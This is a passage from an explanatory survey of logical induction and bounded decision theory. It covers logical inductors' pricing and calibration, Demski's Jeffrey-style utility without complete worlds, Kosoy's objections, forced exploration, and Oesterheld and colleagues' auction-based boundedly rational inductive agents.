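The agent also learns how sentences are related. It may not be able to tell whether the program will output 0, 1 or 2 on input n, but the sum of its day-n prices for the three possibilities approaches $1 as n grows.

If efficient traders can find no pattern in a sequence, the prices approach the frequency with which its sentences are true. For example, suppose the nth sentence is the claim that a certain digit of π is a 7, and that digit is too remote for an efficient trader to calculate by day n. Suppose also that a tenth of these digits are 7s, and that no efficient rule can select a group of them with a different frequency, even by using the market's prices. Then the price of the nth sentence on day n approaches 10 cents. This rules out selling tickets on these sentences for 80 cents forever, which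 relative coherence allowed. But the result describes only the limit, so it does not guarantee a good price for a particular digit, such as the millionth.

Logical inductors are also calibrated in a limited sense. Among the sentences the agent prices at about 80 cents, the proportion that are true approaches 80%, provided that the theorem prover can settle them all and the proportion converges. The proportion may not converge. Suppose sentences come in blocks of 1, 10, 100, 1,000 and so on, and each block has its own remote digit of π. The sentences in a block are all true if its digit is even and all false if it is odd. The agent should price each sentence at 50 cents, but most of the sentences so far will be true after a long true block and false after a long false one. In cases like this, logical induction guarantees only that the proportion keeps returning close to the price.

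### Observations and theorems in one market

A logical inductor can also learn from observation. To represent what the agent observes, we can add sentences b₁, b₂ and so on to the language, where bᵢ means that the ith observed bit is a 1. The axioms imply nothing about these sentences. The limiting prices P∞ then give a probability to every finite string of bits. If M is a universal semimeasure, such as Solomonoff's mixture, there is a constant C above zero such that

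P∞(x) ≥ C × M(x)

for every string x. Garrabrant and colleagues describe this as dominance over the universal semimeasure.

Dominance means that the limiting prices predict almost as well as Solomonoff's mixture. For a sequence that a program computes, the bound on the prices' total error exceeds the earlier bound for the mixture by only −ln C, which is about 6.9 if C is 1/1,000.

However, no constant multiple of M is always at least as large as P∞. Garrabrant and colleagues explain that this is because P∞ gives positive probability to the set of sequences that encode complete consistent theories of arithmetic, while M does not. If M did, a program that uses random bits could print such a theory with positive probability, which is impossible.

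The agent can update on an observation ψ in the usual way, by dividing the price of "φ and ψ" by the price of ψ to get the new price of φ. If ψ is consistent with the axioms, the resulting prices (capped at $1) are a logical inductor for the axioms with ψ added. The deductive process could also reveal observations, such as the bits of a webcam image, alongside theorems. A ticket that pays if both it rains tomorrow and the millionth digit of π is 7 then has a price in the same market as tickets on either claim alone.

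However, dominance applies only to the limiting prices, which the agent never reaches. It also does not ensure that the prior suits an agent that acts. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors, for example, dominate the other universal priors but are unsuitable for such an agent.

### Expected values of unfinished calculations

The utility of an act may depend on a calculation that the agent has not finished, so to choose between acts it needs expected values as well as probabilities. Garrabrant and colleagues define a logically uncertain variable as a formula that, according to the axioms, exactly one number satisfies. An example is the output of a particular program on the input 7. If X is a variable between 0 and 1, and Pₙ is the price on day n, the expectation of X on that day is

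Eₙ(X) = (1/n) Σ Pₙ(X > i/n),

where i runs from 0 to n − 1. Suppose that on day 4 the agent prices "X > 0" at 0.9, "X > 1/4" at 0.6, "X > 1/2" at 0.5 and "X > 3/4" at 0.2. The expectation is then (0.9 + 0.6 + 0.5 + 0.2)/4 = 0.55.

The formula above always gives a result between 0 and 1. Multiplying each possible value by its price and adding the results can give a number outside this range, because the agent may not yet have learned that X has only one value. If it priced both "X = 1" and "X = 1/2" at 90 cents, the sum would be 1.35, although X cannot be greater than 1.

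These expectations converge and eventually behave like ordinary expected values. For example, if a program can efficiently write down three sequences of variables, Xₙ, Yₙ and Zₙ, where Zₙ is the average of Xₙ and Yₙ, then the difference between Eₙ(Zₙ) and the average of Eₙ(Xₙ) and Eₙ(Yₙ) approaches zero. The two may still differ on any particular day, so an agent that ranks its options by these expectations may not yet have a coherent ordering. The definition also extends to any variable with known bounds, but not to unbounded utilities.

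The agent can also form expectations about its own future prices, and a logical inductor comes to satisfy a version of Demski's rule that today's price should equal the average price after further searching. For any efficient sequence of sentences, the difference between the nth sentence's price on day n and the agent's expectation of its price on a chosen later day approaches zero as n grows.

Self-referential sentences do not prevent this. Let the nth sentence be "the price of this sentence on day n is below 80 cents". If the agent were confident the sentence was true, the price would be high enough to make it false, and if the agent were confident it was false, the price would be low enough to make it true. A logical inductor's price for the nth sentence on day n approaches 80 cents, and no efficient trader can reliably predict whether it will be below 80 cents.

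Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, applies logical induction to agents that can read each other's source code. The program FairBot cooperates with another program only if it can prove that the other will cooperate with it. An agent with a logical inductor could instead assign a probability to the other program cooperating, and update it while the search for a proof continues.

### Inductive coherence

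Logical induction strengthens an earlier idea. Garrabrant, Fallenstein and colleagues (2016), in *Inductive Coherence*, had proposed three conditions on an agent's changing probabilities:

- The probability of a contradiction approaches 0.
- If each sentence in an efficient sequence provably implies the next, the probability of the nth sentence at step n converges.
- If exactly one of φₙ, ψₙ and χₙ is provably true for every n, and a program can write down all three sequences efficiently, their probabilities at step n approach a total of 1.

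These conditions already ensure that the agent learns some patterns before it finds the proofs. Suppose φₙ and ψₙ are provably equivalent for every n. The third condition applies to φₙ, "not φₙ" and a contradiction, and to ψₙ, "not φₙ" and a contradiction. The sum of the three probabilities in each group approaches 1, so the difference between the probabilities of φₙ and ψₙ approaches 0. The conditions also imply that the probability of the nth sentence in an efficient sequence of theorems approaches 1, and that the agent's beliefs are coherent in the limit.

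Every logical inductor is inductively coherent. But none of the three conditions involves how often similar sentences are true, which determines a sensible price for a sentence about a remote digit of π.

### How little the criterion guarantees on a given day

A logical inductor is still a logical inductor if we change its prices on any finite number of days, for example by setting all its prices on day 23 to zero. The criterion therefore guarantees nothing about the agent's beliefs on the day it has to make a decision.

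We also cannot compute in general how long the agent needs. Suppose a program could calculate, for any sentence and any margin of error, a day after which the sentence's price would stay within that margin of $1 if the sentence were a theorem. We could then determine whether any sentence is a theorem by searching for a proof and, at the same time, for a margin and a later day on which the price was outside that margin. If the sentence has no proof, non-dogmatism ensures that we would eventually find such a margin and day. But no program can determine whether an arbitrary sentence of arithmetic is a theorem.

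The algorithm is also extremely slow. Each day it runs a growing list of traders and tries one list of prices after another. It checks each list of prices against every way of assigning true or false to the traded sentences, and for 50 sentences there are about 10^15 ways.

How soon the market corrects a mistake depends on the order of the list of traders. Suppose only the 1,000th trader can detect a certain pattern. It starts trading on day 1,000, and its $1-budget version has a weight of 2^(−1,001). The proof guarantees only that this version gains no more than 3 × 2^1,001 dollars, which is more than 10^301, so an error that earns it a few cents a day could last for an extremely long time. The criterion also allows logical inductors to disagree forever about sentences that the axioms do not settle. The choice of a list therefore raises the same problem as the choice of a universal machine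 for Solomonoff's mixture.

Users also cannot make the algorithm concentrate on a particular question, such as whether every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. Garrabrant and colleagues did not intend it for practical use. They suggest that a simpler system, with a small set of fast traders and approximate prices, might learn to follow logical patterns in a limited domain, but they did not test this.

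## Choosing actions under logical uncertainty

A logical inductor gives an agent prices for sentences and expected values for unfinished calculations. To act, the agent also needs a way to value its options and a rule for choosing between them. Both are hard for an agent that cannot work out everything that follows from its beliefs, especially when those beliefs concern its own choice.

### Utility without complete worlds

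In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (2020), Demski argues against what he calls reductive utility, a strict version of the common view that an agent's values can be described by a utility function over complete worlds. In reductive utility, a world is a full physical description of the universe, such as the state of every particle, and a program must be able to compute each world's utility. If the agent cares about beauty, the program has to identify beautiful things from the states of the particles.

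The program computes a utility in this sense by reading the description of a world, which may be an infinite string of bits, and calculating the utility to within any chosen margin. It must stop after finitely many bits, so the unread bits can make little difference to the utility.

This rules out some simple preferences. Suppose an agent can press a button on any day. Pressing it is worth 10, whenever that happens, and never pressing it is worth −10. Each world is a string such as 0001000…, where the 1 marks the day of the press. A program that correctly gave about −10 for the string of all zeros would have to stop after reading some number of them, say a thousand. It would then give the same answer for a string whose first 1 comes on day 1,001, although that world is worth 10. Therefore, no program can compute this utility.

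The agent can still calculate what it needs to make a decision. Suppose it starts with a probability of 1/2 that it will never press the button and 2^(−t−1) that it will first press it on day t. After n days without a press, the probability that it will ever press the button is

2^(−n−1) / (2^(−n−1) + 1/2) = 1 / (1 + 2^n).

Its expected utility is 0 at the start, about −3.3 after one day and about −7.8 after three. Pressing the button today is always worth 10, so the agent presses it immediately.

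Demski bases this on Jeffrey's theory, where the agent can assign a desirability to "I never press the button" without evaluating any complete world. The desirabilities only have to be consistent with one another under Jeffrey's formula. Bolker's algebra contains no complete worlds.

In a comment on the essay, Alex Mennen objects that Jeffrey's theory starts from a fixed prior, which the agent changes only by learning that some proposition is true. People also change their probabilities just by thinking. Demski's preferred version therefore uses logical induction and treats utility as a logically uncertain variable. The agent can receive information about utility in any form, such as the value of one hypothetical case. Its expectations are never fully consistent, but traders that correct the inconsistencies make money and gain influence.

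Such an agent might still put off pressing the button forever if there is some benefit to waiting. Suppose pressing is worth 20 instead of 10 once a certain program has halted. The program will never halt, but the axioms cannot prove this, and the agent's probability that it will halt stays at 0.9. Waiting for the program then seems to be worth

0.9 × 20 + 0.1 × (−10) = 17,

so the agent waits forever and ends up with −10. Its beliefs are coherent, in the same way that a theory of arithmetic with non-standard numbers is consistent. Demski regards this as a problem for whoever builds the agent, since they would need some way to tell it to stop waiting.

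### Kosoy's objections

Kosoy agrees that it is a mistake to define utility on physical states, because the agent would have to redefine its utility whenever its understanding of physics improved. But in a review of Demski's essay, Kosoy argues that Jeffrey's theory only hints at a solution. A complete solution would specify the language in which the agent forms propositions, explain how observations change their desirability, and include some proof about how well such an agent performs. Demski hopes that logical induction can provide all this but has not shown that it does.

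Kosoy also thinks an agent can keep its utility function. One could define utility on the things the agent cares about, such as people, and let the agent learn the underlying physics later. Kosoy's theory of infra-Bayesian physicalism is another solution that keeps a utility function, but it replaces ordinary expected values with infra-Bayesian ones and has other caveats, mainly a condition called the monotonicity principle.

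Demski replies that people may not have one fixed set of things they care about. Someone might think about value partly in terms of classical economics and partly in terms of good and bad "energy" between people. Reconciling the two takes philosophical work that may never be finished, much as a logical inductor never finishes correcting its prices. Kosoy answers that people are only partly coherent, so a machine should learn how their preferences change as a fact about them. Kosoy sees no reason to expect a theory of ideal rationality to reconcile such different ways of thinking about value.

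Kosoy also doubts that anyone needs uncomputable utilities like the one for the button. These utilities are discontinuous, so there may be no best policy. Kosoy would rather understand the computable case first.

Conditional expectations can be uncomputable too. In Kosoy's example, fair coin tosses determine a program's code, and the button goes down on day n if the program halts after n steps. The probability for any given day is computable, because a program can read only a limited amount of its code in n steps. But the probability that the button ever goes down is the probability that a random program halts. This is Chaitin's constant, Ω, which no program can compute.

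To see why, suppose someone knew that the first three binary digits of Ω were 110, so Ω is between 0.75 and 0.875. They could run all programs in parallel until those that had halted had a total probability of at least 0.75. If another program of three bits or fewer halted after that, it would add at least 0.125, and the total would exceed Ω. They would therefore know that no other program that short ever halts. The same method works for any number of digits, so a program that computed Ω could determine whether any given program halts, which is impossible.

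If pressing the button is worth 10 and not pressing it is worth −10, leaving the button to the random program has expected utility 10Ω − 10(1 − Ω) = 20Ω − 10, which is also uncomputable.

In later comments, Demski argues that the difficulty comes from countable additivity. This rule requires the probability that the button ever goes down to equal the sum of the probabilities that it goes down on each day. An agent cannot enforce the rule by adjusting finitely many beliefs, so Demski would drop it. Jeffrey's formula does not need the rule, but Bolker's continuity axiom imposes it.

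Dropping the rule has a cost. Suppose Ω is 0.8, and an agent has the correct probability for every single day but a probability of 0.95 that the button will go down eventually. As the days pass without a press, the second probability should fall towards zero. Instead it approaches

(0.95 − 0.8) / (1 − 0.8) = 0.75.

The agent always expects a press at some point, but does not expect it on any particular day. The Gaifman condition rules out the same mistake in beliefs about numbers.

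Demski also argues that an agent with computable values for events need not have a computable utility function over worlds, so the event-based approach covers more possible agents. He concedes that he has not shown this in detail. Where no best policy exists, he would look for a limit on the agent's losses instead. He accepts that the essay did not make a good case against utility functions in general, and says it offers a plausibly more useful alternative to one particular view.

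### Actions the agent will not take

Once an agent has expected values for events, the simplest decision rule is evidential decision theory, under which the agent takes the action with the highest expected utility conditional on taking it.

Demski and Garrabrant illustrate a problem with this rule using an agent that can take a $5 bill or a $10 bill and cares only about money. If the agent knows that it will take the $5, the probability that it takes the $10 is zero, so calculating what it would get by taking the $10 means dividing zero by zero. *Toward Idealized Decision Theory* (2015) describes the same difficulty for an agent that chooses a whole policy.

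An agent that uses proofs instead of probabilities can take the wrong bill. Demski and Garrabrant describe an agent that searches for a proof of what it would get from each bill. It takes the $5 if it finds a proof that this pays more, and otherwise takes the $10. Let S be the statement "if the agent takes the $5, it gets $5, and if it takes the $10, it gets nothing". If the agent finds a proof of S, it will take the $5. S is then true, because its first half is correct and its second half is true by the rules of logic when the agent doesn't take the $10. The axioms therefore prove that if S is provable, it is true. By Löb's theorem, axioms that prove this also prove S. An agent that searches for long enough will find the proof and take the $5.

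An agent with a logical inductor can be unsure what it will do, so it can condition on either action without dividing by zero. But *Two Major Obstacles for Logical Inductor Decision Theory* (Garrabrant, 2017) shows that it may still take $5 instead of $10 every day. Suppose one trader starts with most of the money in the market. It bets that the agent will get $5 if it takes the $5 and nothing if it takes the $10. Each bet is void if the agent takes the other bill. These bets set the agent's expectations, so the agent takes the $5. The first bet was accurate and the second is void, so the trader loses nothing and can make the same bets the next day. Leike and Hutter's dogmatic priors work in a similar way, since the agent never takes the action that would prove the prior wrong.

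In a case this simple, the agent could prove what each bill is worth and give the result a probability of 1. But an agent often has to rely on experience, from which it may learn nothing about actions it never takes.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory*, a defence of Jeffrey's framework, prompted a discussion of how to learn from actions one did not take. Suppose someone repeatedly chooses between two rooms, one of which contains $100, and then sees what was in both. "I should have chosen the other room" can then be a way of learning what to do next time, rather than a claim about what would have happened. This does not help an agent that sees only the result of its own choice.

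### What forced exploration repairs and costs

Garrabrant considers making the agent explore by taking any action that it thinks it will take with probability below a small number ε. Otherwise, the agent follows its conditional expectations. With ε = 0.01, the agent cannot remain 99.9% sure that it will leave the $10, because that would make it take the $10. The rich trader's second bet then sometimes counts, and the trader loses money. In the long run, the agent takes the $10 on all but about 1% of days. Raising the agent's probability of taking the $10 would not be enough, because the trader loses money only if the agent actually takes it.

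One problem with exploration is that some actions are too dangerous to try. If an agent has a 1 in 1,000 chance of trying a fatal action at each decision, its chance of surviving 1,000 decisions is about 37%.

Exploration can also mislead the agent, because an action may have different effects when the agent is exploring than when it chooses deliberately. In another of Garrabrant's examples, the agent receives the bill it takes plus a bonus of $100 multiplied by the inductor's probability that it would take the $5. The inductor cannot predict when the agent will explore, so on exploration days the bonus is the same whichever bill the agent takes. The agent learns that the $10 bill always pays $5 more, so it ends up taking that bill about 99% of the time and receives about $10 + $1 = $11 on a typical day. If it took the $5 bill 99% of the time, it would usually receive about $5 + $99 = $104.

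For the same reason, an agent will learn to act nasty towards a twin that tries to predict it, even if the agent starts out acting nice. A causal decision theorist might accept both results, but they defeat the purpose of treating the agent's choice as evidence.

Garrabrant's second obstacle is that the agent cannot keep to plans it would have made before it learned something. Suppose the agent must choose between $5 and $10, and knows a random bit that a powerful predictor does not. If the bit is 1, the agent also receives a bonus of $100 multiplied by the predictor's probability that it would have taken the $5 had the bit been 0. The best plan is to take the $5 if the bit is 0 and the $10 if it is 1, which pays an average of (5 + 110)/2 = $57.50. But an agent that sees a 0 takes the $10, because it gains nothing by taking the $5. If it sees a 1, it also takes the $10, but it gets no bonus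 because it can no longer change what it would have done after seeing a 0.

A Bayesian agent could avoid this by using its original prior to choose a policy. A logical inductor has no such prior, because it does not set its prices by updating a single probability distribution on each new theorem.

### Hypotheses that make promises

*A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality* (Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer, 2023) describes an agent that faces a series of decisions. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward it will get, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1. The theory avoids the question of what an untaken action would have produced by defining a reward only for the chosen option. The agent considers only the current round.

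The agent also has a list of hypotheses, such as all programs that run within some time limit. In each round, every hypothesis recommends an option and promises a reward. The agent rejects a hypothesis in any round where the promise is higher than its own estimate. It is a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- On average, its estimates do not exceed its rewards in the long run.
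- If it rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, it must also test that hypothesis infinitely often by following its recommendation. In these tests, the total reward must fall short of the total promised by an amount that grows without limit.

Suppose that in round t the agent can either bet on a remote binary digit of π, which pays 1 if the digit is 1 and 0 otherwise, or take a certain reward of xₜ. One hypothesis always recommends the certain reward and predicts a payoff of exactly xₜ. Because this prediction is always correct, the agent can reject the hypothesis only finitely many times, so from some point on the agent's estimate must be at least xₜ.

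Another hypothesis always recommends the bet and promises 0.49. If the agent cannot predict the digits, and half of the digits on which it tests this hypothesis are 1s, the bet pays 0.5 on average in those tests. The agent then cannot keep rejecting this hypothesis either, so its estimate must eventually be at least 0.49. The same is true for every promise below 0.5.

The agent's estimate therefore approaches at least the larger of 0.5 and xₜ, and its average reward must be at least as high as its average estimate. If xₜ alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, always betting earns an average of 0.5, and always taking the certain reward earns 0.45. The agent must learn to bet when xₜ is 0.3 and decline when it is 0.6, which earns an average of 0.55. As with logical induction, this holds only in the long run, so the theory does not determine how the agent should bet on the first digit it sees.

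### Choosing by auction

Oesterheld and colleagues build such an agent by holding an auction among the hypotheses in each round. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that. The agent follows the highest bidder and uses the bid as its estimate of the reward. The winner pays its bid and receives the agent's reward, so a hypothesis that promises too much loses wealth.

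Every hypothesis also gets a small allowance each round, so that it can eventually bid again. For example, the ith hypothesis could receive 1/(n × i²) in round n. Each hypothesis's total allowance then grows without limit, but the amount paid to all hypotheses per round falls towards zero. The agent's total overestimation never exceeds the total allowance paid to all hypotheses, which after 1,000 rounds is about 12.3, or 0.012 per round.

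The agent tests bad hypotheses less often over time. Suppose the first hypothesis always promises 1 and earns nothing, while the best rival bid is about 0.5. Each test reduces the hypothesis's allowance by about 0.5. Its allowance over a million rounds is about 14.4, so the agent tests it only about 29 times. The agent loses much less this way than by exploring at a fixed rate, but the approach is just as dangerous if a single test could be fatal.

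The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it tests. Otherwise, a hypothesis could calculate what the agent was about to choose, recommend something else and promise a reward of 1. The agent would keep rejecting this hypothesis without ever testing it.

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that if some option guarantees a certain reward each round, and a hypothesis can efficiently identify that option and its guarantee, the agent will earn at least that much on average in the long run. The agent therefore learns to take the $10 bill and, in the limit, avoids Dutch books. They prove a similar result for options whose rewards have a known average but are random or too hard for the agent to predict.

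The theory also covers problems where a logically omniscient agent would contradict itself. Suppose option A yields a reward of 0.5, and option B yields 1 if the agent's program chooses A and 0 if it chooses B. An agent that knew it would choose A would choose B to get 1, and an agent that knew it would choose B would choose A to avoid getting 0. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to choose A almost always, because it receives the predicted 0.5 whenever it follows the hypothesis that recommends A, while B yields 0 whenever the agent chooses it.

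One could object that such an agent always regrets choosing A, since B would have yielded 1. Many theories of learning require an agent's average regret to approach zero, which is possible here if the agent can randomize in a way its environment cannot predict. But minimizing regret can also minimize reward. Suppose option C yields 1/4 + p/2, where p is the probability that the agent chooses C, and option D yields p/4 more than C. An agent that always chooses C gets 0.75 and has a regret of 0.25, since D would have yielded 1. An agent that always chooses D has no regret but gets only 0.25.

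Oesterheld and colleagues' agents generally choose what evidential decision theory recommends in such problems. But a guarantee that depends on a prediction only helps if the predictor can also foresee the agent's tests. In Garrabrant's bonus example, the inductor cannot foresee them, so taking the $5 bill is not guaranteed to bring a large bonus.

### Games between learning agents

When two of these agents play a game against each other, each averages at least its maximin payoff in the long run. This is the highest payoff it can guarantee with a single action, whatever the other player does. In the earlier game between twins, acting nasty guarantees 1 and acting nice guarantees only 0. Oesterheld and colleagues' folk theorem states that for any pattern of play that gives both players more than their maximin payoffs, some pair of boundedly rational inductive agents will converge to a pattern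 arbitrarily close to it. The twins could therefore both act nice almost always and get nearly 5 each, or both act nice in a tenth of the rounds and nasty in the rest, and average only 1.4.

Suppose both twins usually act nice and estimate that they will get 4. A hypothesis recommends acting nasty and promises 7. If an agent tests it only in rounds where the other twin also acts nasty, each test earns 1 and leaves the hypothesis another 6 short of what it promised. The agent can therefore keep rejecting it and go on acting nice.

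These agents care only about the current round, so they cannot sustain cooperation in the usual way, by threatening to punish each other in later rounds. In the proof, both agents instead follow a shared random schedule that determines when each tests its hypotheses and how the other responds. The proof therefore does not show that agents built separately would learn to cooperate.

### Decisions without a prior or a complete ordering

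A boundedly rational inductive agent does not need a single prior. It runs an auction in which each hypothesis's wealth limits its influence. The agent follows the highest bidder, whereas Solomonoff's mixture averages all the predictions.

The agent also has no complete preference ordering over events. It estimates the value of the option it chooses, but the theory does not require it to rank the options it rejects or to have a preference between rain and sunshine. When the expected values of all the options are easy to calculate, it learns to almost always choose the best one, as an expected utility maximizer would. In other cases, there may be no probability and utility functions that represent its choices. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a stronger version of their criterion could give the agent the kind of coherence that logical inductors have.

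They also considered maximizing expected utility directly with a logical inductor's probabilities, but rejected this because of the problem with untaken actions. Randomizing would solve this problem, but they do not think a theory of rationality should require it. They conjecture that one could use logical inductors with some randomization to build agents that meet their criterion.

### Is bounded expected utility enough?

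When Demski first proposed generalizing the arguments for expected utility, he hoped the result could be adapted to logical uncertainty, much as logical induction had adapted the Dutch book argument. Garrabrant was not optimistic. He argued that logical uncertainty is largely a matter of doing probability theory with limited computing power, so it made sense that a weaker kind of Dutch book would help. But he thought a theory of agents within their world requires more than expected utility theory with limited computing power. Even if Demski succeeded, he would have described an agent with preferences over worlds that contain it, which is far from explaining how the agent should choose. Garrabrant also questioned whether Dutch books had helped anyone discover logical induction, though he gave this point little weight.

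Oesterheld and colleagues' theory gives some support to Garrabrant's main objection. It uses a market much like the one in logical induction, but it drops the complete ordering, rather than approximating one, to handle agents whose environment can predict them.

Demski replied that expected utility theory is less well understood than Garrabrant assumed. An argument that justified probability and utility together, without assuming either, might support a different decision theory. Demski added that an explanation found after a discovery can still lead to new results, as he believed had happened with some machine learning methods. He did not expect to reach a full theory of agents within their world. The most he had concrete reason to hope for was a decision theory for logically uncertain agents whose choices stay consistent over time.
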